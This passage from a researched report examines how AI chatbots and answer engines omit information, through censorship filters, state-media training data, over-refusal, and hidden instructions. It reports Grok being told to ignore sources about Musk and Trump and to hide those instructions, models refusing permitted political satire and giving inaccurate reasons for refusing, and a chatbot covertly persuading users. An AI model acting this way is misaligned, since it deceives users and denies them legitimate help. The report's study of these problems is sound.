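Seven of Pan and Xu's nine models date from 2023, and newer Chinese models may suppress information differently. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine models that accept images as well as text, including four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen. They asked the models, in Chinese and English, to describe politically sensitive photographs or to introduce a named person or subject. Two other AI models judged all 21,708 answers, recording refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", wording that advances the government's official account. An answer that described the tanks in Beijing in 1989 as a military parade would count as state-aligned.

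| Model | Open refusals | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

An auditor who counted only refusals would conclude that censorship roughly halved between the first generation and the last. A search for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of the refusals in the study but only 4.6% of the state-aligned answers.

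The true rates of state-aligned framing are probably higher, because the main AI judge missed more than half of the cases that a human expert panel identified in a sample. The trend is less certain evidence of a change in policy, because Yang and colleagues tested small versions of Qwen, and the generations differ in size and design as well as in training.

The researchers also checked each answer against a list of expected facts and found that 84.7% left out at least one or got something wrong. Most of these failures were harmless, since a plain description of a photograph needn't name the event it shows. The rate was higher for the two non-Chinese models (92% in Chinese and 86.5% in English) than for the seven Chinese ones (84% and 82.8%), so anyone who took missing facts as a sign of censorship would have suspected the wrong models.

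### Filters outside the model

Pan and Xu sent their questions through developer interfaces, so they may have missed filters that companies add to their own websites and apps. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) looked for these filters in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. In March 2025, they put 80 sensitive questions to the chat services of Baidu, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They asked every question five times each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. A script typed the questions into each website, and the researchers decrypted the traffic between their browser and the company's server to compare what the server sent with what the screen showed.

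The filters were separate from the language model and acted at several points. Some blocked the question before the service processed it. Others applied at the web search stage, in some cases after the results had come back. A third set checked the answer while the model was writing it. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent a reply naming Xi Jinping, but the website ended up showing only a warning about inappropriate content. Baidu's service sent complete answers but displayed only part of them, sometimes only a word or two.

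Of the 1,200 questions put to each service, Baidu's blocked 504 (42%), Kimi blocked 384 (32%) and DeepSeek blocked 230 (19%). Filters on the question nearly always gave the same result in all five runs. Filters on the answer were much less consistent, because the model worded its answer differently each time. Of the 349 questions they blocked at least once, only 29 were blocked in all five runs. Retrieval seemed less restricted, as the services' searches often returned sites that people in mainland China can't open, including Wikipedia and the New York Times.

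This is unusually direct evidence of suppression. In several services, the traffic contained explicit labels for a content filter and, in many cases, the text the filter had removed. A model that lacked the information could not have produced that text. But the method only works for filters that act after the company has something to remove. Ablove and colleagues did not study suppression through training. A model trained not to mention a subject sends nothing about it to the browser. Most of the filters, by contrast, leave the user with a visible refusal or a cut-off answer.

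### An instruction to ignore sources

The clearest case of a chatbot being instructed to leave something out without telling users comes from the United States. In February 2025, someone asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to print the instructions it followed when answering "Who is the biggest disinformation spreader on X?" According to the technology site eWeek, the instructions included one to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

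A chatbot can invent instructions it never received, so the printout alone would have been weak evidence, but xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the rule. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports his explanation that an employee had added it without asking for approval. Babuschkin also wrote that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the rule as soon as users pointed it out.

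The rule applied to sources, so Grok could follow it and still write a fluent answer with citations. A rule to ignore every source that mentions a leak at the Arden Falls plant would work the same way. It would exclude all three local reports without changing the paragraph about water hardness.

Babuschkin presented the episode as proof that xAI's openness about its instructions worked. Users did find the rule because they could get at the text. However, The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) noted that the instructions also told Grok not to display them, which Babuschkin said was only to keep them from appearing in replies by accident. The rule also came to light only because somebody thought to ask a question for which Musk was an obvious candidate.

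In May 2025, another unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in conversations. Users could see this change in the answers because it added something. xAI then said it would publish Grok's standing instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. In July, users objected to a further change that told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) described in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. This rule names no person or event, but it could still affect which reports Grok uses.

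### Slant inherited from state media

A company can also pass on a government's influence through its training data without anyone there deciding to. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, for long passages that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company that excluded those sites from its training data would still take in most of the copied text.

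To test the effect of such text, the researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 model on Chinese documents. One version got government-scripted news, a second got other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a third got a random sample of web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions about China more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democratic country.

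Waight and colleagues changed the training text themselves, so their experiment can show cause and effect, which Pan and Xu's comparison can't. It also somewhat weakens Pan and Xu's language test, because the extra Chinese text affected answers in other languages, including English. Censored Chinese text could therefore have some effect on a model's English answers too.

Outsiders can't retrain the commercial models of OpenAI or Anthropic in this way, so the researchers asked them the same political questions in Chinese and in English, assuming that a model draws more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. When the questions weren't about China, they picked that answer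 about half the time, as they would by guessing. An AI judge found the same pattern for GPT-4o and two Claude models. The researchers later repeated the comparison on the newest models and reported similar results on their companion site, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*.

The pattern extends beyond China. The researchers looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English.

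All of these tests measured how favourable an answer was, not whether it left out facts, and a flattering answer may still contain every fact that matters. But omissions could spread by the same route, since a model can't learn from a report that censors deleted before anyone collected the page. Answer engines can also pick up state media when they search. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembled 118 million state media articles, found that retrieving articles written for foreign audiences widened the differences between answers in different languages.

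### Refusing to criticise governments

American models are also more likely to refuse requests to criticise some governments than others. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026, the Board tested ten models from six companies, all but one of them American, by asking for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, including Japan and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of requests about the freer ones, although the Board sent every request in English from Australia.

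Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests about the restrictive places and 16% of the others. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of the first group and none of the second, and Grok 4 Fast refused none in either. Some of the report's other figures for individual models conflict. According to the text, Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, but a table lists its refusal rate for Taiwan as 25%.

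Taiwan also fits poorly with the idea that models are following local law. It strongly protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of requests about the other four free places. General caution about disputed subjects might explain this better than any law in Taiwan.

The Board counted some evasive replies as refusals, such as a limerick with nothing critical in it. It could do this because the request stated what the reply had to contain, whereas a question about tap water doesn't. The 34% also doesn't measure how often information was missing, since a person who can't get a flyer written has lost some help but may know all the facts.

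The explanations given for refusals were often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president on the grounds that it couldn't target any political figure, regardless of country. But it wrote all five flyers that the Board requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons don't reliably explain its behaviour. It says that training data, later tuning and deliberate restrictions are all possible causes, and that it can't tell them apart.

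### Why answers rarely reveal intent

Refusals are easy to count. Pan and Xu's method, which combines a list of stock phrases with a length limit, agreed with human judgments more than 90% of the time, and the Oversight Board's automatic classifier did so 97% of the time. Silent omissions take more judgment to count. In the study by Yang and colleagues, agreement among the three human experts was 0.97 out of 1 on refusals, 0.62 on whether answers had missing or wrong facts, and 0.39 on state-aligned framing.

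Working out why something is missing is harder still. As *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* explains, a developer's home region affects the training text, the languages the model supports and the moderation rules at once. An outsider who sees only the answers can't easily separate these influences. Osmonbekov (2026) similarly says in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that neither the findings on state media nor those on political criticism show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models.

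Repeating the question helps only up to a point. In the made-up figures for Arden Falls, about 66% of answers omit the leak when nobody interferes. If the operator suppressed it completely, every answer would omit it. A single answer that omits the leak is only about 1.5 times (1/0.66) as likely under suppression as without interference. Ten independent answers that all omit it are about 64 times (1/0.66¹⁰) as likely.

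If the leak is missing from every answer, that rules out bad luck but doesn't prove suppression. The leak would also be missing every time if publishers' blocks and gaps in the search index kept all three local reports out of retrieval. Since both causes would produce the same answers, an auditor couldn't tell them apart by repeating the question, even ten thousand times.

Evidence of intent therefore has to come from outside the answers, and it can still be incomplete. Grok's instructions showed what the rule was, but the claim that one employee acted alone comes only from xAI. A law can establish a motive without showing that the motive explains a particular reply. Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall popular with tourists. They suggest the cause may be some nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong, but they can't be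 sure.

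## Do readers notice what is missing, and does it change their views?

Reading any summary about water hardness might shift the Arden Falls resident's opinion, and a one-sided summary might pull her towards the side it gives. She might also sense that something is missing and look elsewhere. Researchers have tested the effects of one-sided summaries fairly well, but they have hardly tested whether readers of AI answers notice omissions.

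### One-sided summaries shift attitudes a little

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment on search summaries. The team is separate from the one that audited Google's Overviews, and it registered its hypotheses in advance. In April 2025, it showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. About a fifth of participants saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from the same results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

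Participants then rated the topic on six-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial. Those who saw a benefits summary were 0.38 points more favourable than those who saw no summary, and those who saw a harms summary were 0.40 points less favourable. The table gives each shift towards the summary's side in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| What participants reported | Benefits summary | Harms summary |
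|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the topic | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to act, such as drinking raw milk | 0.09 (could be chance) | 0.21 |
| Support for a related policy | 0.04 (could be chance) | 0.23 |

An effect of 0.25 is small. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the benefits summary would be more favourable than a randomly chosen person who read no summary about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The differences between the table's two columns could mean that warnings persuade better than praise, or they could be due to chance.

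Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than summaries in the middle. The estimates imply that harms summaries shifted attitudes by about 0.53 points at the top and 0.27 in the middle. Placement had no clear effect on intentions or policy support.

Benefits summaries influenced attitudes and intentions more among people who knew little about the topic, but there was no clear pattern for harms summaries. Both kinds had more influence on people who generally trusted AI, though not on every outcome. Participants rated their familiarity with the topic after seeing the page, so the page may have affected those ratings.

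Summaries of the same twelve results moved people in opposite directions, so one-sidedness clearly mattered. Nobody saw a balanced summary, so the experiment can't show whether one would also have moved opinion. It also tested framing in a single sitting, which lasted a median of under five minutes, and participants couldn't click the links.

The study by Xu, Dash and colleagues also doesn't isolate the effect of omission. Its summary of the benefits of raw milk left out the harms, but four results about harms were still on the page. A chatbot's answer about Arden Falls might have nothing next to it that mentions the leak. The researchers asked participants whether they found the summary useful and trusted it, but don't report asking whether it seemed one-sided. Participants trusted the benefits and harms summaries about equally.

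### Larger effects, and how typical they are

A smaller experiment, described in UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users?*, found a much larger effect. Seventy people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers had deliberately chosen summaries that drastically changed the tone, for example from negative to positive.

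Such reversals are rare. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the experiment, tested four models that are now old. About 22% of summaries had a different tone from their source, but only 1.4% to 2.2% of the summaries of Amazon reviews turned a negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral.

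Summaries of online discussions can also change how readers see other people's opinions. Goyal's team, who audited Reddit Answers, didn't test this but cite an experiment by Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), *Narratives and Perspectives*, in which 144 people read simulated threads. Participants moved further towards the majority view when the page showed what percentage of commenters agreed or disagreed than when they read the comments alone. Written summaries made polarised threads seem more balanced than they were, and participants changed their opinions less.

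A summary can sound fair and still hide how lopsided a discussion was. If forty people in Arden Falls wrote that their water smelled of paint and two wrote that it didn't, "residents disagree about the smell" would be true but would leave out that nearly all of them smelled paint. Readers may also be less likely to check the original discussion. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries reduced engagement on simulated platforms, although they improved the quality of comments.

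Psychologists studied this kind of influence before chatbots existed. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that search rankings biased towards one candidate could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and that the bias could be disguised so that participants showed no awareness of it. Epstein's later experiments found that a single answer from an answer box or a voice assistant could also shift preferences. Several of these experiments asked Americans about an Australian election that most knew little about, so the effects may be smaller for candidates voters know well.

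Real answers also tend to be less slanted than the ones in these experiments. Just before the 2026 US midterms, 160 ChatGPT users asked election questions in their own accounts with the memory feature on and off. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that memory made a difference in slant of only about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. The slant tended to favour the user's party and seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, not from their sources or tone.

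The evidence on whether such mild slants influence people is mixed. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), chatbots changed people's opinions when instructed to argue for a side, but ordinary informational conversations had no meaningful effect. But Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) found in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* that AI-written history could influence readers even when nobody had asked for a slant.

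The effects of a single summary may also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI, but only 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained after a month. Xu, Dash and colleagues measured attitudes only right after people had seen the page.

### People with half the facts feel just as well informed

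No published experiment appears to have removed a fact from an AI answer and then tested whether readers noticed. The closest study, *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024), did not involve AI. It asked 1,261 Americans to read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up and to recommend whether it should merge with another school. One group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Each of the other two groups read the neutral point and the arguments for only one side.

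Readers given about half the information and readers given all of it rated its adequacy about the same and felt equally competent to decide. The estimated difference in adequacy ratings was 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of about 0.02 either way. But about 88% of those who saw only the arguments for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of those who read everything and 23% of those who saw only the arguments against. The readers with less information were also more confident, averaging 71 out of 100 compared with 65 for those who read everything.

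Half of the readers who had seen only one side then read the missing arguments. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that they would stick with their first recommendation, and about two-thirds did. But enough of the others switched that the group recommended merging at about the same rate as readers who had seen all the arguments from the start. Missing information may be easier to correct than a firmly held opinion, if somebody supplies it. Participants also said they were quite curious to read a second article, although they had no particular reason to think their first was incomplete.

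This experiment comes closer to omission than the one by Xu, Dash and colleagues, because the missing arguments appeared nowhere else on the page. But it still removed one side of a debate, so it can't separate the effect of missing information from the effect of one-sidedness. It also measured whether readers felt adequately informed, not whether they could say what was missing. Someone who knows that schools have budgets and bus routes might notice that an article mentions neither, but she would have far fewer clues that it had left out a leak nobody had told her about.

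Older research suggests the same. Psychologists use the term "omission neglect" for the tendency to judge by what is on the page and ignore what isn't. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* notes that a cue about missing information can help, but someone has to provide it. In Arden Falls, a line under the answer saying "This answer does not cover local news from the past week" might work. The operator could add it without knowing about the leak.

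A general warning about bias may be less useful. The Ukrainian news agency UNN, in *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, reports on a *Science Advances* paper in which about 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty with help from a biased AI. Their views moved towards the AI's position even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. Such a warning gives people a reason to doubt the AI but doesn't tell them which facts to look for.

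Experts can also miss one-sided help. The Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel, in *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, reports an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts evaluated a fictional farming programme with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The analysts made four choices about method, each between two defensible options, and a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Although 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, only 15% openly acknowledged it. But these agents argued for their options, and Anthropic had made their preferences unusually strong.

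Citations can make readers less alert, even though they show where an answer came from. Columbia Journalism Review describes interviews in which people scanned an AI answer's citations for familiar names such as the New York Times and took them as a sign of credibility. A link to the water utility might reassure the resident in the same way, and few people click such links.

### Persuading people and keeping them unaware

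The strongest evidence against large effects on opinion is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

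Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI can't make people listen, even though it can win a debate.

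That limit doesn't apply to omission. A chatbot can change the resident's mind about the chemical plant only if it gets her to talk about the plant and then convinces her. But it can keep her from learning about the leak just by answering the question she asked and not mentioning the leak, even if she believes nothing false about the plant or never thinks about it.

The two experiments also measure different outcomes. Velez and colleagues tested whether people who already had a view changed it. With a leak, the important outcome is whether a resident finds out in time to stop drinking the water. A survey on attitudes to chemical regulation could find no change among residents who had missed the story.

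Indirect evidence suggests that the choice of facts matters even when an AI isn't told to persuade. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI tries to talk people out of conspiracy theories. An AI with no instructions to persuade, but with permission to give relevant facts and counterarguments, still reduced belief by about 12 points, which was not detectably less than the standard persuasive version. An AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument reduced belief much less. If facts account for most of the effect, withholding them should leave many beliefs unchanged. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't secretly remove a fact from an answer that otherwise looked complete.

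The result from Velez and colleagues still gives some reason to doubt that omission has large effects. People in their experiment kept hearing about the economy from other sources, and the resident has other sources too. If her neighbours are talking about dead fish, or if she listens to local radio, it won't matter much that the chatbot left out the leak. Omission should matter most for topics that people know little about and wouldn't otherwise hear of. For a familiar policy debate, leaving out a few arguments may well have as little effect as covertly adding them.

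### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would randomly assign people to five groups. The first would read an answer that includes a sentence about the leak. The second would read the same answer with that sentence replaced by a harmless one of equal length, so that neither length nor fluency revealed the omission. The third would get a refusal, the fourth would get the answer with the sentence cut and a note about its limits added, and the fifth would read nothing.

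The group that reads nothing is needed to tell whether an omission falsely reassures people or only leaves them unaware. Suppose 70% of that group think the water is safe, compared with 30% of people who read about the leak. If 70% of people who read an answer that omits the leak also think the water is safe, the omission has only left them unaware. If 85% think so, the answer has falsely reassured people by looking complete. Xu, Dash and colleagues couldn't have detected this difference, because even their comparison group saw all twelve results.

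The researchers should first watch what people do, such as whether they search again or open a source, and only then ask whether anything important was missing. Asking earlier would itself act as a cue. They would also have to put the question to people who read the complete answer, since some readers will say that something is missing from any answer. If 30% of those with the incomplete answer say so, and 25% of those with the complete one, readers can barely tell the two apart. The usual measure of detection converts both rates to positions on a bell curve and subtracts:

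d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.25) = −0.52 − (−0.67) = 0.15.

A score of zero would mean that readers could not detect the omission. The experiment would need about 1,250 people in each of those two groups to have a good chance of distinguishing 30% from 25%.

Research on shopping has already used part of this design. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi and colleagues, compares review summaries that give both good and bad points with summaries that give only the good ones. It measures dealer appointments and purchases, which can show whether leaving out complaints changes what people buy. But a shopper who buys a car may have missed the omission, or noticed it and bought the car anyway. The test would therefore need to record both what readers do and what they think is missing, using events they haven't already heard about.

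## Is an omission in an answer harder to detect than a demotion in a feed?

Besides readers, a newspaper or an auditor might catch a missing leak. The Arden Falls newspaper could notice that chatbots never link to its story, and an auditor could put the same question to an engine a hundred times. If a social media platform had instead pushed the story far down people's feeds, they would have other ways to find out. Researchers who study feeds have found demotion hard to establish too, although omission seems harder to detect because a demoted post is still there and an omitted fact isn't.

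### How people look for demotion

The clearest evidence comes from comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. For a 2022 study of political content, Huszár and colleagues used a randomly chosen group of users whom Twitter, now X, had kept on a chronological feed. Amplification is the extra reach that posts get from ranking. If a party's posts reached 150 of every 1,000 people in the ranked feed and 100 of every 1,000 in the chronological one, ranking amplified them by 50%. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) reports that Twitter's ranking amplified right-leaning content in six of the seven countries studied. The Twitter study also found no significant link between an individual politician's party and amplification, so the result depended on what the researchers measured.

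Outside researchers can randomise feeds too, but only for users who agree to take part. Many instead use test accounts, automated profiles that follow, like or watch according to a script. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a study by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, who ran 120 test accounts on X during the 2024 US presidential election. Right-leaning accounts benefited most when X showed people posts from accounts they didn't follow. Other researchers run what *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) calls crowdsourced audits, in which volunteers may, for example, donate a copy of their account data or let a browser extension record their feeds. These audits capture what real people saw, but volunteers may not be typical users.

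People who post can also check their own view counts. In a US survey that Ibrahim and Girmay cite, users most often diagnosed a "shadow ban", where a platform reduces their visibility without telling them, from a drop in these and similar figures (44%), while 42% had checked from a second account.

Published code can show what a platform penalises. In 2023, Twitter released much of its ranking code, along with a formula that multiplied the predicted chance of each reaction by a weight. The weight was 0.5 for a like and −369 for a report to moderators. A post with a 1% predicted chance of a report therefore lost 3.69 points, while a guaranteed like would add only 0.5. But Twitter withheld the training data and some sensitive code, and outsiders can't confirm that a platform is running the code it published.

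In an earlier study, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2021) looked for shadow bans across 2.5 million Twitter profiles. Twitter had blamed such restrictions on bugs, but the researchers concluded that random bugs were statistically unlikely to explain the pattern, and that restricted accounts tended to cluster among people who interacted with one another. Ibrahim and Girmay, however, cite the same study to argue that much of the public evidence for shadow banning does not hold up under careful measurement. Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023) repeatedly tested about 25,000 US accounts and found that shadow bans were rare and concentrated among accounts that behaved like bots.

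### Half a million observations from 67 accounts

Ibrahim and Girmay's own audit shows how easily a feed can seem to suppress something. In April 2026, they recorded the views and reactions of 2,753 TikTok videos every hour. The videos came from 67 accounts, chosen in advance to represent opposing sides on US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump and Israel/Palestine. They measured reach 556,946 times, each time dividing a video's views by its account's followers.

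When they pooled all the measurements, as earlier audits had done, one side seemed to get less reach, and the probability of such a gap arising by chance was below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. When they calculated a single value for each account, the gap disappeared. Hourly snapshots of one video are nearly copies of each other, and videos from one account share an audience. The usual formula for the number of independent observations is

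n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of measurements, m is the number per account and ρ is the correlation between measurements from the same account. Here m is about 8,313. If ρ were 0.5, a made-up but plausible value, the 556,946 measurements would be worth only about 134 independent ones. The side that looked suppressed also had larger accounts and, on Israel/Palestine, posted mostly in Arabic.

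The sample was still large enough to detect big differences. Accounts that opposed Trump or supported the Palestinians got more reactions per view than those on the other side. If one account were picked at random from each side, the anti-Trump account would have the higher rate about 76% of the time and the pro-Palestinian account about 82%, ignoring ties. The audit therefore rules out moderate or large suppression of these accounts' reach, but not small effects.

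It also couldn't detect the demotion of a single post, and Ibrahim and Girmay don't claim that it could. If TikTok demoted only the newspaper's video about the leak, the newspaper's median reach would barely change.

### Who has a right to an explanation

In the EU, a platform that reduces the visibility of a user's post may have to tell the user, who may then not need an audit to find out. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires services that store users' content to give a user clear and specific reasons when they restrict a post for being illegal or breaking their terms. The article explicitly counts demotion as a restriction. The notice must state the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. All but the smallest platforms must also offer a free complaints process and file their reasons in a public database.

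In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken this duty by restricting the visibility of Danny Mekić's account without adequately explaining why to Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher. But the duty doesn't cover a post that ranks low only because the system expects few people to like it.

Nothing comparable seems to protect a source that an answer leaves out. Article 17 protects people who gave a service content to store, whereas the Arden Falls newspaper published its story on its own site, where a search engine found it. According to the act's preamble, the owners of indexed websites don't count as active users of a search engine. Now that ChatGPT is classified as a search engine under the act, OpenAI has to assess risks to society and pay for independent audits, but these duties concern the whole service. The UK's new rules similarly require Google to explain in general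 terms how it uses publishers' content, but not to give reasons for any particular answer.

Extending the duty to omissions would be difficult. A person or a rule decides to restrict a post, but an answer may omit the leak only because a rewritten query failed to find it. An answer about tap water also leaves out millions of pages, and no company could notify all their owners. A narrower duty might work if it applied only when an operator deliberately excludes a named source or subject, as when Grok was instructed to ignore certain sources about Musk and Trump.

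### What is left to find, and what to compare it with

A demoted post usually stays on its author's profile, where anyone with the link can open it. The omitted story is also still available on the newspaper's website, but nothing in the answer directs the resident to it.

Feeds can also leave things out. A platform typically picks a limited set of candidate posts for each person and ranks only those, so some posts will never appear however far the person scrolls. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) cites research on ranked search which found that getting into the candidate set affects exposure more than position does. So some of what people call demotion is closer to omission.

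A chronological feed gives auditors a natural baseline because ordering posts by time requires no judgment about what matters. It still favours people who post often, and some feeds have no useful chronological version. TikTok's main feed, for example, consists largely of videos from strangers, which is partly why Ibrahim and Girmay had to rely on views per follower, which reflect both TikTok's choices and the audience's.

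Answers have no default like a feed's chronological order, where two careful people wouldn't disagree about which of two posts is newer. An auditor could compare an answer with the ordinary search results, with the pages it cites or with another engine's answer, and might reach a different verdict each time. Two careful people could also disagree about whether an answer on tap water should mention a leak that may not have reached the town's supply.

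### A lost citation has an owner

Publishers watch AI citations closely because links bring readers and money. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, November 2026) reported that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by up to 90% while their Google rankings held steady. The 90% figure is the largest drop, so the typical loss may have been much smaller.

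Other companies that track AI answers for marketers have measured similar falls. Promptwatch found that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations fell from 3.83% in late July and early August to 0.52% in mid-August, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Promptwatch suspected a change in how ChatGPT chooses sources but couldn't rule out a fault in its own data collection.

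A fault now seems less likely, because a second company found much the same thing with a different measure. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* reports figures from Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software. ChatGPT cited Reddit in 19.1% of US answers in March and 2.3% in September. Wikipedia fell from 14.1% to 2.9%, and the New York Post dropped out of the 200 most-cited sites. Because Ahrefs had added new questions between those months, it also checked about 25,000 that it had asked in both. Every site on its chart moved in the same direction on those questions as in the full data.

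These figures show that sources lost citations, but they don't show that anyone suppressed them. Ahrefs suggests that ChatGPT now favours original sources over sites that summarise them. PubMed, a database of medical research, rose from 64th to fourth place, which may well improve answers to health questions. The same preference could do harm in Arden Falls if it led ChatGPT to cite the water utility instead of the newspaper and the utility was slow to mention the leak. *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Waugh, 2026) reports that chatbots often ignore local news publishers even on local matters such as councils and crime.

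A lost citation can also be a false alarm, so the newspaper's editor can infer very little from the link's disappearance on Thursday alone. Search Engine Journal's *AI Citations* describes an Ahrefs study that followed about 37,500 citations in five AI products for 20 days. At least half had gone by the second day, but about three-quarters of the losses were temporary. In many cases, Gemini and Copilot had given an answer without any citations.

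Visitor numbers can mislead publishers too. In October, recorded visits from ChatGPT suddenly fell by about 45% on many sites. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Traffic Drop Appears To Be A Tracking Problem* reports that many of ChatGPT's links had stopped carrying the tag that identifies a visitor's source. On about 500 pages that an Adobe manager examined, recorded visits from ChatGPT fell by about 31,000 a day, while visits with no identified source rose by about 26,000. Missing tags could explain up to 84% of the fall on those pages.

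Publishers have recently begun to get figures directly from AI companies. On 10 November, OpenAI opened its Business Hub, which gives website owners totals for the past 28 days. Search Engine Journal's *Core Update, ChatGPT Business Hub & AI Mode's New Model* (2026) reports that the publication's own site had 353,356 mentions and 2,663 clicks, or about one click for every 133 mentions. To sign up, businesses must agree not to pursue certain legal claims against OpenAI. Digiday's *ChatGPT’s new business hub is an early ‘search console moment’ for publishers* reports that these could include disputes over content they have already published, although OpenAI said it hadn't intended that.

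Google has also started giving publishers click data from its AI features, under an order from the UK's competition regulator. Digiday's *The anatomy of publishers’ Google AI click-data dilemma* notes that the data doesn't show what people searched for or where the link appeared. On social media, the newspaper can see how many views its post about the leak received. But the editor couldn't learn from Google's click data or OpenAI's 28-day total whether the story appeared when residents asked about their water on Wednesday night.

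No one receives figures on the leak itself. If an engine reports the leak but cites only the radio station, the newspaper loses a citation but the resident still gets the warning. The editor's figures can also be good while the resident learns nothing about the leak. Residents most need to know about it, and no company sends them a report on what its answers left out.

### Who can repeat the test

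Answers have a big advantage for detection, because anyone can ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly. The *AI search visibility report* (2026) from the media-monitoring company Meltwater analysed 12.7 million answers to about 120,000 questions across eight AI products in October 2026, an average of roughly 106 answers per question.

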